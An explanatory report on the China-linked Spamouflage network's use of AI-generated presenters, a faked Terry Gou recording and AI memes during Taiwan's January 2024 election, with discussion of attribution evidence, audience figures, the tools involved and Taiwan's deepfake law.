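# Spamouflage and AI-generated content in Taiwan's January 2024 election

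## The Spamouflage network and the election it targeted

Spamouflage is a covert online network, linked to the Chinese state, that has posted pro-Beijing material in bulk since at least 2019. Around Taiwan's presidential and legislative elections of 13 January 2024, it posted videos with computer-generated newsreaders, a faked recording of a businessman who had left the presidential race, and AI-made memes against the governing party's candidate. Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (2024) reported that the company's analysts had never before seen a state actor use AI content to try to influence a foreign election. The analysts judged that the material had not swayed people.

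Security researchers call such a campaign an influence operation, an organised effort to shape opinion abroad while hiding who is behind it. It works through inauthentic accounts, which are social media accounts run under false identities as part of a coordinated group.

### Three names and a great many websites

The name Spamouflage, a blend of "spam" and "camouflage", dates from 2019, when Graphika, a company that maps online communities, published the first report on the network. Google calls the network Dragonbridge and Microsoft calls it Storm-1376. According to Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*, most of its output is clips of animals, landscapes, food and sport with no political message, and a small share of posts on current events is scattered among them.

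Microsoft counted Spamouflage material on over 175 websites and in 58 languages. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues, 2023) lists more than 50 platforms, including a Nigerian discussion forum and a local Australian one, and notes that a little of the material was in Latin and Welsh. A single account would typically post the same article five to ten times over a few days. Other accounts did the same elsewhere, so one article could appear hundreds of times. This made the material hard to remove completely, but Meta's analysts suspected that the operators may simply have been filling a production quota.

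### An audience made largely of itself

Researchers estimate a campaign's reach, the number of real people who saw its material, from views, downloads or shares. Reach does not establish that the material had an effect, meaning that it changed what people believed or how they voted. Before 2024, Spamouflage reached so few people that there was little reason to ask about its effect.

The network's follower counts can be misleading. When Meta took down 7,704 of its Facebook accounts and 954 of its Pages in 2023, about 560,000 accounts were following those Pages. The followers came mostly from Vietnam, Bangladesh and Brazil, none of which the operation targeted. Nimmo and colleagues concluded that the operators had bought the Pages, along with their fake followers, from spammers. One Page switched abruptly from lingerie advertisements in Chinese to posts in English about riots in Kazakhstan.

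Google's YouTube figures cover two years, and the 2023 figures come from *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024* (Butler, 2024).

| Spamouflage on YouTube | 2022 (Google) | 2023 (Butler) |
|---|---|---|
| Channels disabled | 53,177 | over 57,000 |
| Channels with no subscribers | 58% | 80% |
| Videos with no views | 42% | 30% |
| Videos with fewer than 100 views | 83% | over 65% |

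The share of videos that reached 100 views rose from 17% to something under 35%, which looks like modest progress. Even these small numbers probably overstate the real audience, because Google says almost all the engagement in both years came from the network's own accounts. Google's early closures also lower the figures, since they leave channels little time to find viewers. In 2023, however, the security firm Mandiant, whose findings Butler reports, saw a small group of accounts on X that posed as US residents and drew more interest from apparently real users than the network usually did.

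### The link to the Chinese police

The most detailed public evidence about the people behind the network comes from a US criminal case that the Justice Department announced in April 2023 in *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*. Prosecutors accused 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police, of harassing Chinese dissidents in the United States. They alleged that the officers belonged to a "912 Special Project Working Group", which worked from a ministry building in Beijing and created thousands of fake personas.

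According to the allegations, the work resembled an ordinary office job. Ministry headquarters set the topics, and the group tracked each officer's performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without detection. Investigators obtained a guide for new members on opening accounts with temporary email addresses and posting without seeming to flood a platform. Stars and Stripes (2023) cited an example from the court papers. In September 2021, "Marlon Pindos", a Facebook user supposedly from the Philippines, posted a video mocking a Chinese critic in New York, and "Lacey Sutton" soon commented in Chinese, calling the man disgusting.

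The link between Spamouflage and the police rests partly on US charges that were not proven at trial, because every defendant was at large. Murphy noted for Bloomberg that US authorities did not use the name Spamouflage. According to FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, researchers at Meta and the *Rolling Stone* reporter Adam Rawnsley connected the case to the network by finding the same content in the US court filing and in Meta's material on Spamouflage. Meta also had its own evidence. In *Raising Online Defenses Through Transparency and Collaboration*, Rosen (2023) announced that the company had confirmed for the first time that many separate clusters of accounts were one operation, and had linked it to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement, whom it did not name.

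OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned a website that published personal details of over 20 dissidents under the odd title "pro-Japan exhibition hall". In 2024, OpenAI had found a site with that exact title as its logo and attributed it to Spamouflage. The status reports indicated that the operations involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. An insider may well exaggerate the scale of the work to please superiors, but exaggeration would not easily explain the matching title.

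The evidence makes police involvement in Spamouflage very probable, but it doesn't show that the 912 group runs the whole network or identify the office that ordered the posts about Taiwan. The only hint about that office comes from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). Its *As Taiwan voted, Beijing spammed AI avatars, faked paternity tests and ‘leaked’* (2024) refers to a Taiwanese intelligence memo about a meeting in December 2023 at which senior Chinese officials coordinated their efforts to influence the election. ASPI says the officials came from the Taiwan Affairs Office, the ministries of defence and state security, and the Communist Party's propaganda department, and does not list the police ministry.

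### The first AI presenters

Spamouflage had tried out computer-generated newsreaders more than a year before Taiwan's vote. In late 2022, Graphika's researchers found two videos from a made-up outlet called "Wolf News". One accused the US government of empty rhetoric on gun violence, and the other stressed that the world economy needed China and the United States to cooperate. Both used the network's usual stock pictures and robotic English voiceover, but added a computer-generated man and woman as news anchors.

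Graphika's *Deepfake It Till You Make It*, published in February 2023, reports that the researchers first took the pair for paid actors. A reverse image search then found the same two faces in unrelated marketing videos in several languages. In one, an advertisement for freight brokers, the man introduces himself as "Mr. Cruise" and says he is an avatar. Synthesia, a British company that sells AI-made video for marketing and training, listed the two faces in its catalogue as "Jason" and "Anna". Its rules prohibited political content.

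Such a figure is an AI presenter, a computer-generated person who reads a script on video. Despite Graphika's title, it is not a deepfake in the stricter sense, which is audio or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. (A cheapfake deceives in a similar way without AI, through ordinary editing or by showing real material out of context.) An AI presenter inexpensively makes a script look like a news broadcast. Synthesia's subscriptions started at $30 a month, and a video took minutes to make.

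Spamouflage was the first state-aligned operation that Graphika had seen use video of invented people, but the scripts were full of grammatical mistakes, and none of the videos Graphika identified passed 300 views. The network kept using AI presenters anyway. Microsoft dates their use to at least February 2023 and saw the volume increase in the months before Taiwan voted.

### Three candidates and a failed alliance

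President Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had reached her term limit, and her vice president, Lai Ching-te, ran to succeed her. Hou Yu-ih, the mayor of New Taipei, ran for the Kuomintang (KMT), the main opposition party, and Ko Wen-je, a former mayor of Taipei, ran for the much younger Taiwan People's Party (TPP).

Beijing objects to the DPP over Taiwan's status. The Chinese Communist Party regards the island as a breakaway province and reserves the right to take it by force, while DPP leaders hold that Taiwan is already a sovereign and independent country. The KMT works more closely with Beijing and accepts the "92 Consensus", a formula that treats Taiwan and the mainland as parts of one China. Ko wanted to restart dialogue with Beijing. *Targeting Taiwan*, a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), points to a longer-term worry for Beijing,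 which is that the share of people in Taiwan who call themselves solely Taiwanese rose from 17.6% in 1992 to 62.8% in 2023. Peaceful unification would need a friendly government in Taipei and a reversal of that trend. DFRLab also found that China's official media attacked the DPP on Facebook without openly endorsing its rivals. Those outlets have clear ties to the state, and their posts are separate from Spamouflage's.

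The opposition KMT and TPP planned a joint presidential ticket, but the plan collapsed in November 2023. Hung, Fu and colleagues describe the quarrel over this "blue-white" cooperation, named after the parties' colours, in *AI Disinformation Attacks and Taiwan's Responses during the 2024 Presidential Election*. Terry Gou, the billionaire founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, had been running as an independent and withdrew the same month. Hou and Ko divided the opposition vote, and Lai won with about 40%.

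ASPI saw Spamouflage sharply increase its posts against the DPP after the joint ticket failed. Beijing had just lost the simplest route to a DPP defeat. The network may have been reacting to that, or just getting busier as polling day approached, and the public evidence doesn't show which. The most common story was that Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim, had secretly agreed to buy US$65 billion of American weapons in return for help in the election. ASPI found no authoritative report of such a deal. Other posts accused Lai of embezzling military funds, and groups of accounts posted sexual insults in replies to Lin Ching-yi, a DPP candidate for the legislature.

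### How an account gets assigned to the network

Attribution is a judgement, made with some degree of confidence, about who ran an operation. If an account called Lai corrupt in January 2024, that message alone does not show who ran the account, because many Taiwanese voters also thought he was corrupt.

ASPI found that the accounts attacking Lai and Hsiao had earlier targeted the Chinese virologist Yan Limeng, the exiled businessman Guo Wengui and various Chinese dissidents, and had spread false claims about Japan's release of treated wastewater. These were all themes of previous Spamouflage campaigns, and a Taiwanese voter who disliked the candidates would have little reason to post about all of them. However, accounts can change hands. Google found that the network bought them in bulk, and in *#PuppetMaster*, Fulde-Hardy (2026) traced some of its recent Facebook accounts to a seller in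 Bangladesh. An account's oldest posts may therefore come from a previous owner, so the useful evidence is overlap with the network's own earlier targets.

The accounts also tended to post between 9am and 9pm Beijing time. This is weaker evidence of the operators' location in Taiwan's case than it would be in America's, because Taipei and Beijing keep the same time. The breaks in activity are more useful evidence. Nimmo and colleagues found clusters of Spamouflage accounts that were busy in mid-morning and early afternoon, stopped for lunch and supper, and resumed in the evening. This suggests people working shifts in an office, though it doesn't show which side of the strait the office is on.

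The accounts and campaigns also shared content. Meta's analysts found hundreds of accounts posting the same first-person comment, sometimes with a serial number still attached, as though someone had pasted it from a numbered list. Microsoft found the same AI presenter in videos about Myanmar and in a campaign aimed at Taiwan. ASPI noticed that an e-book smearing President Tsai had first appeared on Zenodo, a research repository where Spamouflage had earlier planted a fake paper blaming the United States for Covid-19.

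No single clue proves a link to Spamouflage, and a platform has data that outsiders lack. Meta, for instance, could tell that clusters hundreds of miles apart were going online through the same proxy servers, which disguise a user's location. Without that kind of data, ASPI called the link only "very likely".

Researchers can also use the same reasoning to tell operations apart. ASPI attributed a fake paternity test and a batch of supposedly leaked government documents to a different China-based group. That group's X accounts posed as Indian citizens, and almost all of them had reposted the same account, which Meta had already exposed as part of another network.

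In December 2023 Graphika described a third operation, an effort to manipulate discussion of Taiwanese politics that had been active since May 2022. According to Digital Watch's *Fake social media accounts are spreading misinformation about Taiwanese elections*, it used over 800 fake accounts and 13 Facebook pages to repost videos that mostly favoured the KMT. The accounts posed as Taiwanese residents and kept up with local news. Graphika's *Agitate the Debate* attributed the activity to no specific actor, so it is not evidence about Spamouflage.

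## The "Secret History" videos and their AI presenters

On 2 January 2024, eleven days before the vote, Spamouflage accounts began posting heavily on social media about an anonymous e-book that attacked President Tsai Ing-wen. Two days later they were posting videos in which AI presenters read from it. According to Butler, this was the largest Spamouflage campaign using generative AI that Google had seen up to June 2024.

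Tsai was not standing for re-election, so the book could hurt the DPP's candidates only through their association with her. Some of the network's other material was more direct. Butler mentions a song whose lyrics told people not to vote for the party.

### The book

*The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen* ran to 318 pages and about 100,000 words. Its author used the pen name Lin Leshu and has not been publicly identified. *From Taipei to Brussels*, a policy brief by Ferenczy and Lau that draws on research by the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab, describes the text as a mixture of facts and political rumours. The text falsely accused Tsai of corruption and made false claims about her private life.

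Someone uploaded the file to Zenodo, a research repository. ASPI then saw Spamouflage accounts post about it in bulk on X, Facebook, Reddit, WeChat and TikTok, and send the link to prominent Chinese-language commentators. The network also posted links to the book and its own clips in comments under ordinary users' YouTube videos, probably to reach their viewers, since it had almost no audience of its own. Hung and colleagues report that the book also reached Wikipedia.

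Accounts of when the book appeared differ by several weeks. Ferenczy and Lau say it surfaced in December 2023. Li (2024) says late 2023 in *Seeing is not believing (part II)*, an analysis for the Taiwan FactCheck Center. Hung and colleagues write that it "suddenly appeared" on the eve of the election. ASPI dates the mass posting to 2 January but gives no date for the upload.

These sources probably describe two different events, a quiet upload in December and a more conspicuous push in January. That would match Butler's observation that Spamouflage prepares material ahead of predictable events such as elections. Jerry Yu, an analyst at Doublethink Lab, also called December a turning point, after which the false stories about Tsai's "secret history" came out, Taiwan News reported.

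Sources also disagree about whether AI wrote the book. *Election Interference and Information Manipulation*, the German Marshall Fund's report on an April 2024 meeting with Taiwanese civil-society groups, describes the text as "AI-generated". A feature in the Taipei Times (2025) lists "even entire books" in a passage on AI-made fakes but doesn't name this one. Neither offers evidence, such as an analysis of the text. ASPI, Butler, Li, and Ferenczy and Lau mention AI only in connection with the videos.

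A language model could have drafted or padded such a book by late 2023, but office staff could also have pasted together 318 pages of old rumours. The surviving clues don't show whether AI was used to write the text, though its use in the videos is well documented.

### A script and a source

The book initially puzzled researchers. GIJN's *Lessons from Taiwan's Resistance to an Election Disinformation Wave* quotes Tim Niven of Doublethink Lab, who told *Foreign Policy*, "Nobody's reading a spammy book that someone spammed into their email." He and other researchers soon concluded that the book served as "a script for generative AI videos" and as an apparently legitimate source for those videos to cite.

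The first of these uses gave the network enough text for its AI presenters to read in many videos made within a few days. The operators could take a short passage from the 318 pages for each clip without writing anything new. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), which published the article, describes dozens of videos on Instagram and TikTok in which AI newscasters and influencers read out short sections.

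The second use was to make the rumours look better founded than they were. Viewers can easily dismiss an anonymous account that calls the president corrupt, but a newsreader quoting a long document that they can find on a research repository may seem more credible. Both come from the same operation, so neither corroborates the other.

Niven describes the book as a script, and there is good evidence for this because the presenters read it aloud. It's harder to show that the book worked as a source. Ferenczy and Lau found its contents on low-profile news sites, but that doesn't show that anyone outside the network came to trust it.

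### The presenters and the tools

Butler describes AI-generated hosts who spoke to the camera like newsreaders. Some looked realistic at first glance, while others were plainly computer animations. Posts quoting a Taipei Times report of 11 January, reproduced in Newsweek Japan's *China is posting fake videos of president* (2024), mention hosts who resembled newscasters, foreigners and Santa Claus. A Santa Claus host probably wouldn't make a corruption story more credible, so at least some of the operators seem to have cared more about variety or volume than about persuading anyone.

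Researchers have connected three commercial products to the videos:

- CapCut is a video editor from ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok. ASPI says that the operators edited some of the videos with it, and Ferenczy and Lau say that they used it to create the AI videos.
- D-ID, which ASPI describes as a US-based company, sells "speaking portraits", photorealistic faces that deliver a script. ASPI found that at least one video appeared to use a D-ID presenter available only to paying subscribers.
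- Weta365 is an app from Mobvoi, a Chinese AI company founded by the former Google scientist Li Zhifei. ASPI thought that another of the videos came from it.

ASPI does not suggest that D-ID knowingly helped. It is more suspicious of Mobvoi, because a case study on the Weta365 website shows Chinese police officers using the app for training videos. ASPI takes this to imply that Mobvoi may cooperate more deeply with the security services. That inference seems weak, because the case study shows only that the police were a customer, and police forces also buy ordinary software.

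According to Microsoft, the Myanmar videos that shared a presenter with a Taiwan campaign blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar, in Mandarin and English. The operators could easily change the subject by keeping the face and replacing the script. The shared face is limited evidence that the same group made both sets of videos, because a presenter from a company's catalogue is available to any customer, and two unrelated groups could use the same one.

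AI presenters mainly saved labour. A conventional news-style video needs someone to appear on screen, someone to record the voice, and a new recording for every change of wording or language. The operators could use AI presenters to produce versions in several Chinese languages, including Cantonese, with little extra effort. Li reports that the Taiwan FactCheck Center tried some readily available tools and found that a user could make an AI film of decent quality in under thirty minutes.

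Graphika found only two AI-presenter videos from Spamouflage in late 2022, but in January 2024 the network posted hundreds in a week. Doublethink Lab expected this kind of saving to increase the volume of Chinese disinformation. Yu said the aim was to "create volume for belief", presumably meaning that people may come to accept a claim if they see it often enough.

AI did much less to improve the scripts. Butler says the network's videos around the election had awkward phrasing that suggested machine translation. The operators also still needed accounts to post the clips and people to watch them. Li writes that fake accounts shared the videos first, with identical comments underneath. Li also reports that, according to Taiwan's Investigation Bureau, Facebook pages run from countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar then boosted AI videos of this kind. The videos went on to local Taiwanese groups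 that normally discussed entertainment, religion or community affairs, which were more likely to reach real voters than a new YouTube channel with no subscribers.

### Clues to the book's origin

Whoever prepared the e-book removed most of its metadata, the hidden record of how a file was created. ASPI could still tell from what remained that the file came from WPS, a word processor made by the Chinese company Kingsoft and common only in mainland China.

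Ferenczy and Lau also point to the kind of errors, found throughout the text, that arise when simplified Chinese characters, the mainland standard, are converted into the traditional characters used in Taiwan. Software often makes these errors because one simplified character can correspond to several traditional ones. The simplified 发, for example, stands for both 發 ("send out") and 髮 ("hair"). Someone who writes in traditional characters would be unlikely to confuse the two.

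The wording of the videos gave a similar hint. An unnamed Taiwanese security official said the clips contained Chinese phrases not routinely used in Taiwan, according to *China may be behind fake videos of Taiwan's leader, report says* (2024), a Bloomberg story in Daily Maverick.

These clues make it likely that somebody from the mainland worked on the material, but they don't identify an organisation. A forger could have planted them, but one who wanted them found would have had little reason to strip out most of the metadata. The use of Zenodo is more specific evidence of Spamouflage's involvement, because Spamouflage had used the site for its fake paper on the origins of Covid-19, although other people can use it too.

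The best evidence of Spamouflage's involvement comes from the accounts that promoted the book. ASPI linked them to the network as an outside researcher, and Google, which has its own account data, attributed the YouTube campaign to Spamouflage without qualification.

It is less clear which part of the Chinese state was responsible. The security official said the campaign had the characteristics of an operation by the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, but gave no public evidence for this, at least in Bloomberg's account. The US criminal case against Chinese police officers concerned a different body, the Ministry of Public Security. Both ministries may have been involved. ASPI says internal communications released in the US case show the network coordinating with other agencies. It names the foreign ministry and the United Front Work Department, the Communist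 Party body that cultivates allies outside the party, but not the Ministry of State Security.

### What the numbers count

The figures for the campaign measure quite different things, and only the download figure says anything about an audience.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| At least 490 | YouTube videos that referred to the book, 4 to 10 January | ASPI |
| "Thousands" | YouTube videos and comments together, in the days before the election | Butler |
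| Over 20 | Versions of the AI videos, mainly on YouTube and TikTok | Ferenczy and Lau |
| Over 27,000 | Downloads of the book | Ferenczy and Lau |

ASPI's figure works out to about 70 videos a day. If there were only a few dozen versions, the accounts must have uploaded each one many times. Spamouflage had long done the same with articles.

The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *AI-Generated Disinformation in the 2024 Taiwan Presidential Election* (2025), which summarizes research by the political scientist Austin Wang, mentions more than 20 new YouTube channels whose virtual anchors read from Chinese state media articles attacking DPP politicians. This figure is easy to confuse with the "over 20" versions, but the summary does not connect the anchors with the e-book.

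The 27,000 downloads are slightly at odds with Niven's remark that nobody would read the book, but they show little more than that the file attracted some attention. One person can download a file twice, automated accounts can download it, and journalists and researchers investigating the campaign would have needed copies too. But the figure leaves out people who saw the book's claims only in a video or a post.

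### The missing view counts

No source gives view counts for the "Secret History" videos. Butler says the campaign had limited reach, with practically no engagement from real users, and that Taiwanese newspapers noticed the low views at the time. Hung and colleagues, by contrast, say the story "spread rapidly among the masses on the internet", but they give no audience figures. Google's published statistics on Spamouflage channels cover the whole network in 2023, so they don't show how many views these videos received.

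Butler's account deserves more weight because Google had the data. But Google also had an interest in reporting that false videos on its platform had found no audience, and outsiders cannot check this claim. Its assessment covers only YouTube and does not show how many people saw the clips on TikTok, Facebook or Instagram.

The figures are missing largely because YouTube acted quickly. ASPI's count of videos ends on 10 January, and YouTube then suspended all the channels. Closing a channel removes its public pages, including the view counts, comments and upload dates. Researchers may still have copies of the videos. Ferenczy and Lau, for example, illustrate the Cantonese version with a file saved on Google Drive. Such a copy preserves the presenter and the script, but it doesn't show how many people watched the original.

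ASPI complained that researchers had no access to archives of what the platforms had taken down. Wang goes further and argues that platforms should disclose foreign operations instead of immediately deleting the content that users report, so that the public can recognise past manipulation and researchers can study it. However, if false videos stay online in the last week of a campaign, more voters may see them. An archive would avoid most of that problem, because YouTube could hide a channel from the public on the day it found it and still give researchers the videos, view counts and dates.

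Nearly three years later, researchers were still complaining about limited access to platform data. In *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, Jao (2026) writes that companies' reports mostly cover who did what and whom the companies blocked, with seldom any analysis of how the accounts worked together. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate. In the United States, the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would require large platforms to open their data to independent researchers. Taiwan's communications regulator drafted a platform bill in 2022, but it never reached the legislature because of concerns about free speech.

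### What the toolmakers owed

ASPI also argued that companies whose products the operators used, such as D-ID and Synthesia (the company behind the "Wolf News" presenters), should check their clients more rigorously. If they would not, it said, governments should consider making AI companies liable for defamation or for facilitating electoral interference.

The D-ID video is a fairly good argument for checking clients. The presenter required a paid subscription, so the company presumably had some record of who was paying, and it could see what the presenter was reading. Written rules don't seem to be enough, since Synthesia's ban on political content had not kept Spamouflage out. Liability would give companies a stronger reason to check, but it might also lead them to refuse legitimate political customers, because a firm that sells cheap video by subscription can't easily judge whether a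 script about a foreign president is defamatory.

CapCut and Weta365 both belong to Chinese companies, so if Western providers became stricter, Spamouflage could make more of its videos with Chinese tools. Taiwan's law was not much help either. Li notes that the government relied on rules against intentionally spreading false information to influence an election, but investigators would struggle to find the people responsible, let alone prove their intent.

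ASPI urged Western governments and companies to reconsider funding Chinese AI firms whose products could serve political warfare. Mobvoi, for example, had received money from Google, Volkswagen and Sequoia Capital China. ASPI argued that any successful firm of this kind would have capabilities the Communist Party wanted, and that China's National Intelligence Law would oblige it to cooperate. Withholding investment might slow the development of better tools, but it would have made little difference to the "Secret History" videos, which needed only products that were already on sale.

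## Faked voices, altered videos and AI-made memes

On election day, 13 January 2024, Spamouflage posted videos with audio of Terry Gou appearing to endorse another candidate for president. Gou, the Foxconn founder, had left the race in November and never formally endorsed anyone. According to Microsoft, YouTube acted on the videos before they reached a significant number of users.

Microsoft doesn't name the candidate but notes that a fake letter in Gou's name had endorsed the same person a few days earlier. That letter supported the KMT's Hou Yu-ih and his running mate, Jaw Shaw-kong, as Wu, Lin and Chung reported in *Gou's office says it could take legal action over letter* (2024).

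### The letter and the recording

The letter was dated 9 January and spread widely on social media and messaging apps from 11 January. The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *【假借冠名】網傳「台灣阿銘的公開信」?* (2024) rated it false the same day. Gou's spokesperson told the fact-checkers that his office had not issued it. Gou's Facebook page had had no new posts since 2 December, and someone who knew his writing thought the style was too close to classical Chinese.

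The letter seems to have come from inside Taiwan. John Hsuan, honorary deputy chairman of the chipmaker United Microelectronics, told reporters that it had passed through his hands and expressed what Gou wanted to say. Gou's office accused him of making this up and reserved the right to sue. Hsuan would not say that he had written the letter, so its author is still uncertain, but his remarks are a good reason to doubt that Spamouflage forged it. Microsoft's report attributes only the recording to Spamouflage and says that the letter "had circulated online", although CyberScoop's *Chinese hackers turn to AI to meddle in elections* reports that Microsoft attributed both.

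By election day, politicians were already arguing in public about whom Gou favoured. According to Wu and colleagues, a KMT committee member claimed that Gou had told her by phone in November that he could not support Ko Wen-je. Jaw said that if Gou didn't deny this, he was tacitly confirming it. Spamouflage could therefore add a faked voice to a story that was already in the news.

Microsoft called the voice "likely" AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. This shows that the recording was fake but not how it was made, and Microsoft reports no forensic test. A human impersonator could have produced it, but AI was probably easier for a network already using synthetic voices in bulk.

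Sources also disagree somewhat about the size of the audience. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes an AI-generated video, released in Taiwan on election day, in which a former rival seemed to endorse a candidate. This is almost certainly the Gou recording, and according to the paper it had hundreds of thousands of views. Neither the paper nor Microsoft gives an exact count, and copies on other platforms might explain the difference. The higher figure is hard to rely on without knowing where those views occurred. Even a large audience would have had only a few hours to act on the recording before the polls closed.

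### The countdown memes

In December, Spamouflage promoted a series of AI-generated memes that counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP from power. It used some of them to accuse Lai Ching-te of embezzling money from the government's Forward-looking Infrastructure Development Program.

The operators used AI to make a new picture for each day of the countdown, but they carelessly captioned the memes in the mainland's simplified characters, so a Taiwanese reader could see at a glance that they were not local. Whoever prepared the e-book about President Tsai had at least tried to use traditional characters.

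### Fakes with no confirmed maker

Microsoft also published a timeline of AI content from the campaign. According to the timeline, Spamouflage amplified several of the items and created content in at least two campaigns. Some readers took this as a much broader claim. On Cofacts, a crowd-sourced fact-checking site, a contributor called E cited the report as confirmation that China had used AI to make a whole list of items, including the videos about Lai's supposed mistresses.

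The people who spread a fake can have different aims from the person who made it. In December 2023, a deepfake on TikTok showed the Chinese leader Xi Jinping telling Taiwanese voters to cherish their right to vote. In *Seeing is not believing*, Li traced one of the earliest copies to an account that regularly mocked Xi, so the video probably began as satire. Other users then added captions that presented it as a sincere message of goodwill and expressed support for KMT and TPP candidates.

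The first prominent deepfake of the campaign was a 58-second recording that newsrooms received by email in August 2023, while Lai was visiting Paraguay. A voice like Ko Wen-je's said people who turned out to support Lai in the United States were paid 800 dollars each (probably Taiwan dollars, or about US$25). The Taiwan FactCheck Center's *2024選舉查證筆記第一集* (2023) describes the speech as disordered and incomplete. Ko's party denied that the recording was real and reported it to the authorities. According to Hung and colleagues, outside experts struggled to tell whether it was forged, but on 25 August Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was very likely a deepfake.

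The bureau's finding covered how the recording was made but not who made it. In December, the German Marshall Fund's *Taiwan's Election* still reported no known concrete evidence linking the recording to China. The content also gives little indication of who was responsible, because a clip of Ko attacking Lai could damage both men.

The motive behind a video of the US congressman Rob Wittman is also unclear. In the video, which appeared in late December, Wittman seemed to endorse Lai and his running mate, Hsiao Bi-khim. Li found that someone had dubbed a Washington television station's 2022 interview about the war in Ukraine with a synthetic voice. The video most likely started on a private TikTok account and then moved to Reddit, Facebook and PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum. The voice was not much like Wittman's and the lips sometimes didn't match, but few people in Taiwan knew what he sounded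 like. Li does not attribute the video to anyone. A supporter of Lai might have made it to help him, but a false American endorsement would also have suited the message of Spamouflage accounts, which were calling Lai and Hsiao "America's pets".

The evidence of coordination is better for a video in which a female AI presenter repeated rumours, about ten years old, that Lai had mistresses and children with them. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found 101 accounts that had posted, shared or commented on the video, and 98 of them had published their first posts between September and December 2022. They had posted almost nothing else, and their profile pictures came from other users or celebrities. Somebody had apparently opened the accounts in a batch and kept them for about a year. This is strong evidence of an organised operation, but it does not show who ran it, because sellers of bulk accounts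 presumably have many customers.

Software can't settle these questions alone. Chen's *面對AI假訊息挑戰 專家籲工具與人協作的重要性* (2024) describes a recording, presented by Asia Fact Check Lab head Lee Chih-te, in which Lai seemed to criticise Tsai. A detection platform found no obvious edits and rated the voice as highly similar to Lai's. Lee's team still concluded that the recording was very likely AI-generated, because the speaker never paused or drew breath. They traced it to a Chinese social media account that had posted false information before. Such an account may belong to the state or to a private user.

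### Wang's study of the altered campaign video

Austin Wang studied how one of the fakes affected public opinion. Lai had released a campaign video called *On the Road* in early January. On 9 January, accounts on X, Facebook and TikTok simultaneously posted a version with synthetic speech and altered lip movements, in which Lai seemed to admit having an illegitimate child and to fear that a sex scandal would be exposed. Hundreds of personal accounts and groups shared it on Facebook, and similar videos reached the messaging app Line.

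The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's summary of the study links the video to Chinese actors because the video contained many simplified characters and the channels that spread it also shared Chinese state media. Neither clue is specific to Spamouflage.

Wang found that public interest in the rumour rose sharply after the mass release, and that attention moved away from Lai's policies and polling. The video had no significant effect on public opinion overall, but supporters of Lai's opponents rated him more negatively after 9 January.

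The summary gives no survey source, sample size or statistical method, so readers can't tell how large the drop was or how confident to be in it. In one place it wrongly dates the mass release to 2025. It also dates the altered video's first appearance to November 2023, before Lai had released the original, though that date may refer to an earlier video about the same rumour.

A more serious problem is that a fake DNA test was also reviving the rumour that week. An anonymous user of BreachForums, a hacking forum, had uploaded the test on 7 January as supposed proof that Lai had an illegitimate son. The numbers in its columns were misaligned, and the box for the conclusion was empty. ASPI attributed the test to a China-based network other than Spamouflage. It counted nearly 20,000 mentions of the "illegitimate son" by inauthentic accounts, more than 13,000 of them on 12 January, the day before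 the vote.

Taiwan's mainstream media reported the story on 9 and 10 January, according to Hung and colleagues, and a KMT legislative candidate and a former legislator spoke about it publicly. The China Times, a Taiwanese newspaper that reportedly takes instructions from Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office, also covered it. Someone who looked up the rumour that week could have heard of it from any of these sources without seeing the altered video.

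If Wang compared opinion before and after 9 January, as the summary suggests, the result reflects all of this material together. A researcher could isolate the video's effect by showing it to a random half of a sample and comparing the two halves' ratings of Lai. Ratings could also have fallen because partisans often become more hostile to the other side's candidate as an election approaches. The people whose opinion of Lai fell already supported somebody else, so he probably lost few votes as a result. The week's rumours very likely attracted attention, but the study, at least as summarised, can't show how much of that was due to AI.

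### What Microsoft meant by "first"

Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* describes Taiwan as the first case of its kind that the company's threat analysts had "witnessed". Microsoft could not rule out earlier cases that its analysts had missed or could not attribute to a state. If investigators traced the Ko recording to China, for instance, the first known case would move back to August 2023.

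The claim also covers actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party in general, of which Spamouflage was the most prolific. It is limited to states interfering in other countries' elections, so it doesn't rule out other earlier uses of AI in elections. Spamouflage had also used AI-generated content before. The "Wolf News" presenters had appeared in late 2022, and Microsoft had seen the network use AI-generated pictures of the Hawaii wildfires in August 2023.

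### A deepfake law that nobody used

Li wrote after the election that Taiwan had no regulations on AI-generated content apart from guidelines for government agencies. That was true of AI in general, but the legislature had added rules on deepfakes to the election laws in mid-2023. Lin (2026), in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works*, explains the procedure in Article 51-3 of the Public Officials Election and Recall Act:

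1. The protection begins with the official notice of an election, typically 40 to 120 days before the vote. It covers candidates, prospective candidates and the parties to a recall vote.
2. A candidate who appears in a suspected deepfake asks the police for a forensic examination.
3. If the police verify that the material is a deepfake, the candidate can demand that platforms remove it, and must send a copy of the demand to the Central Election Commission.
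4. The platforms have two days to act, and the commission can fine those that don't.

The commission confirmed that it had received no requests as of May 2026. In October 2026, Lin concluded that nobody had ever reported an election deepfake through the procedure.

The law's deepfake rules probably didn't cover most of these fakes from the 2024 election. The Ko recording appeared in August 2023, before the protected period. Gou was no longer a candidate when Spamouflage imitated him, and Wittman never was one. The AI presenter who talked about Lai's alleged mistresses didn't imitate a real person, so that video would probably fall outside the law's definition of a deepfake. Lai's altered campaign video fits the rules best, but it spread four days before the vote, and a police examination followed by a two-day deadline would have used up most of the remaining time.

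The police may also be unable to provide the verification the law requires. In 2023 they examined a video that supposedly showed Cheng Wen-tsan, then vice premier, entering a hotel room with a woman, and could not conclusively establish that it was fake.

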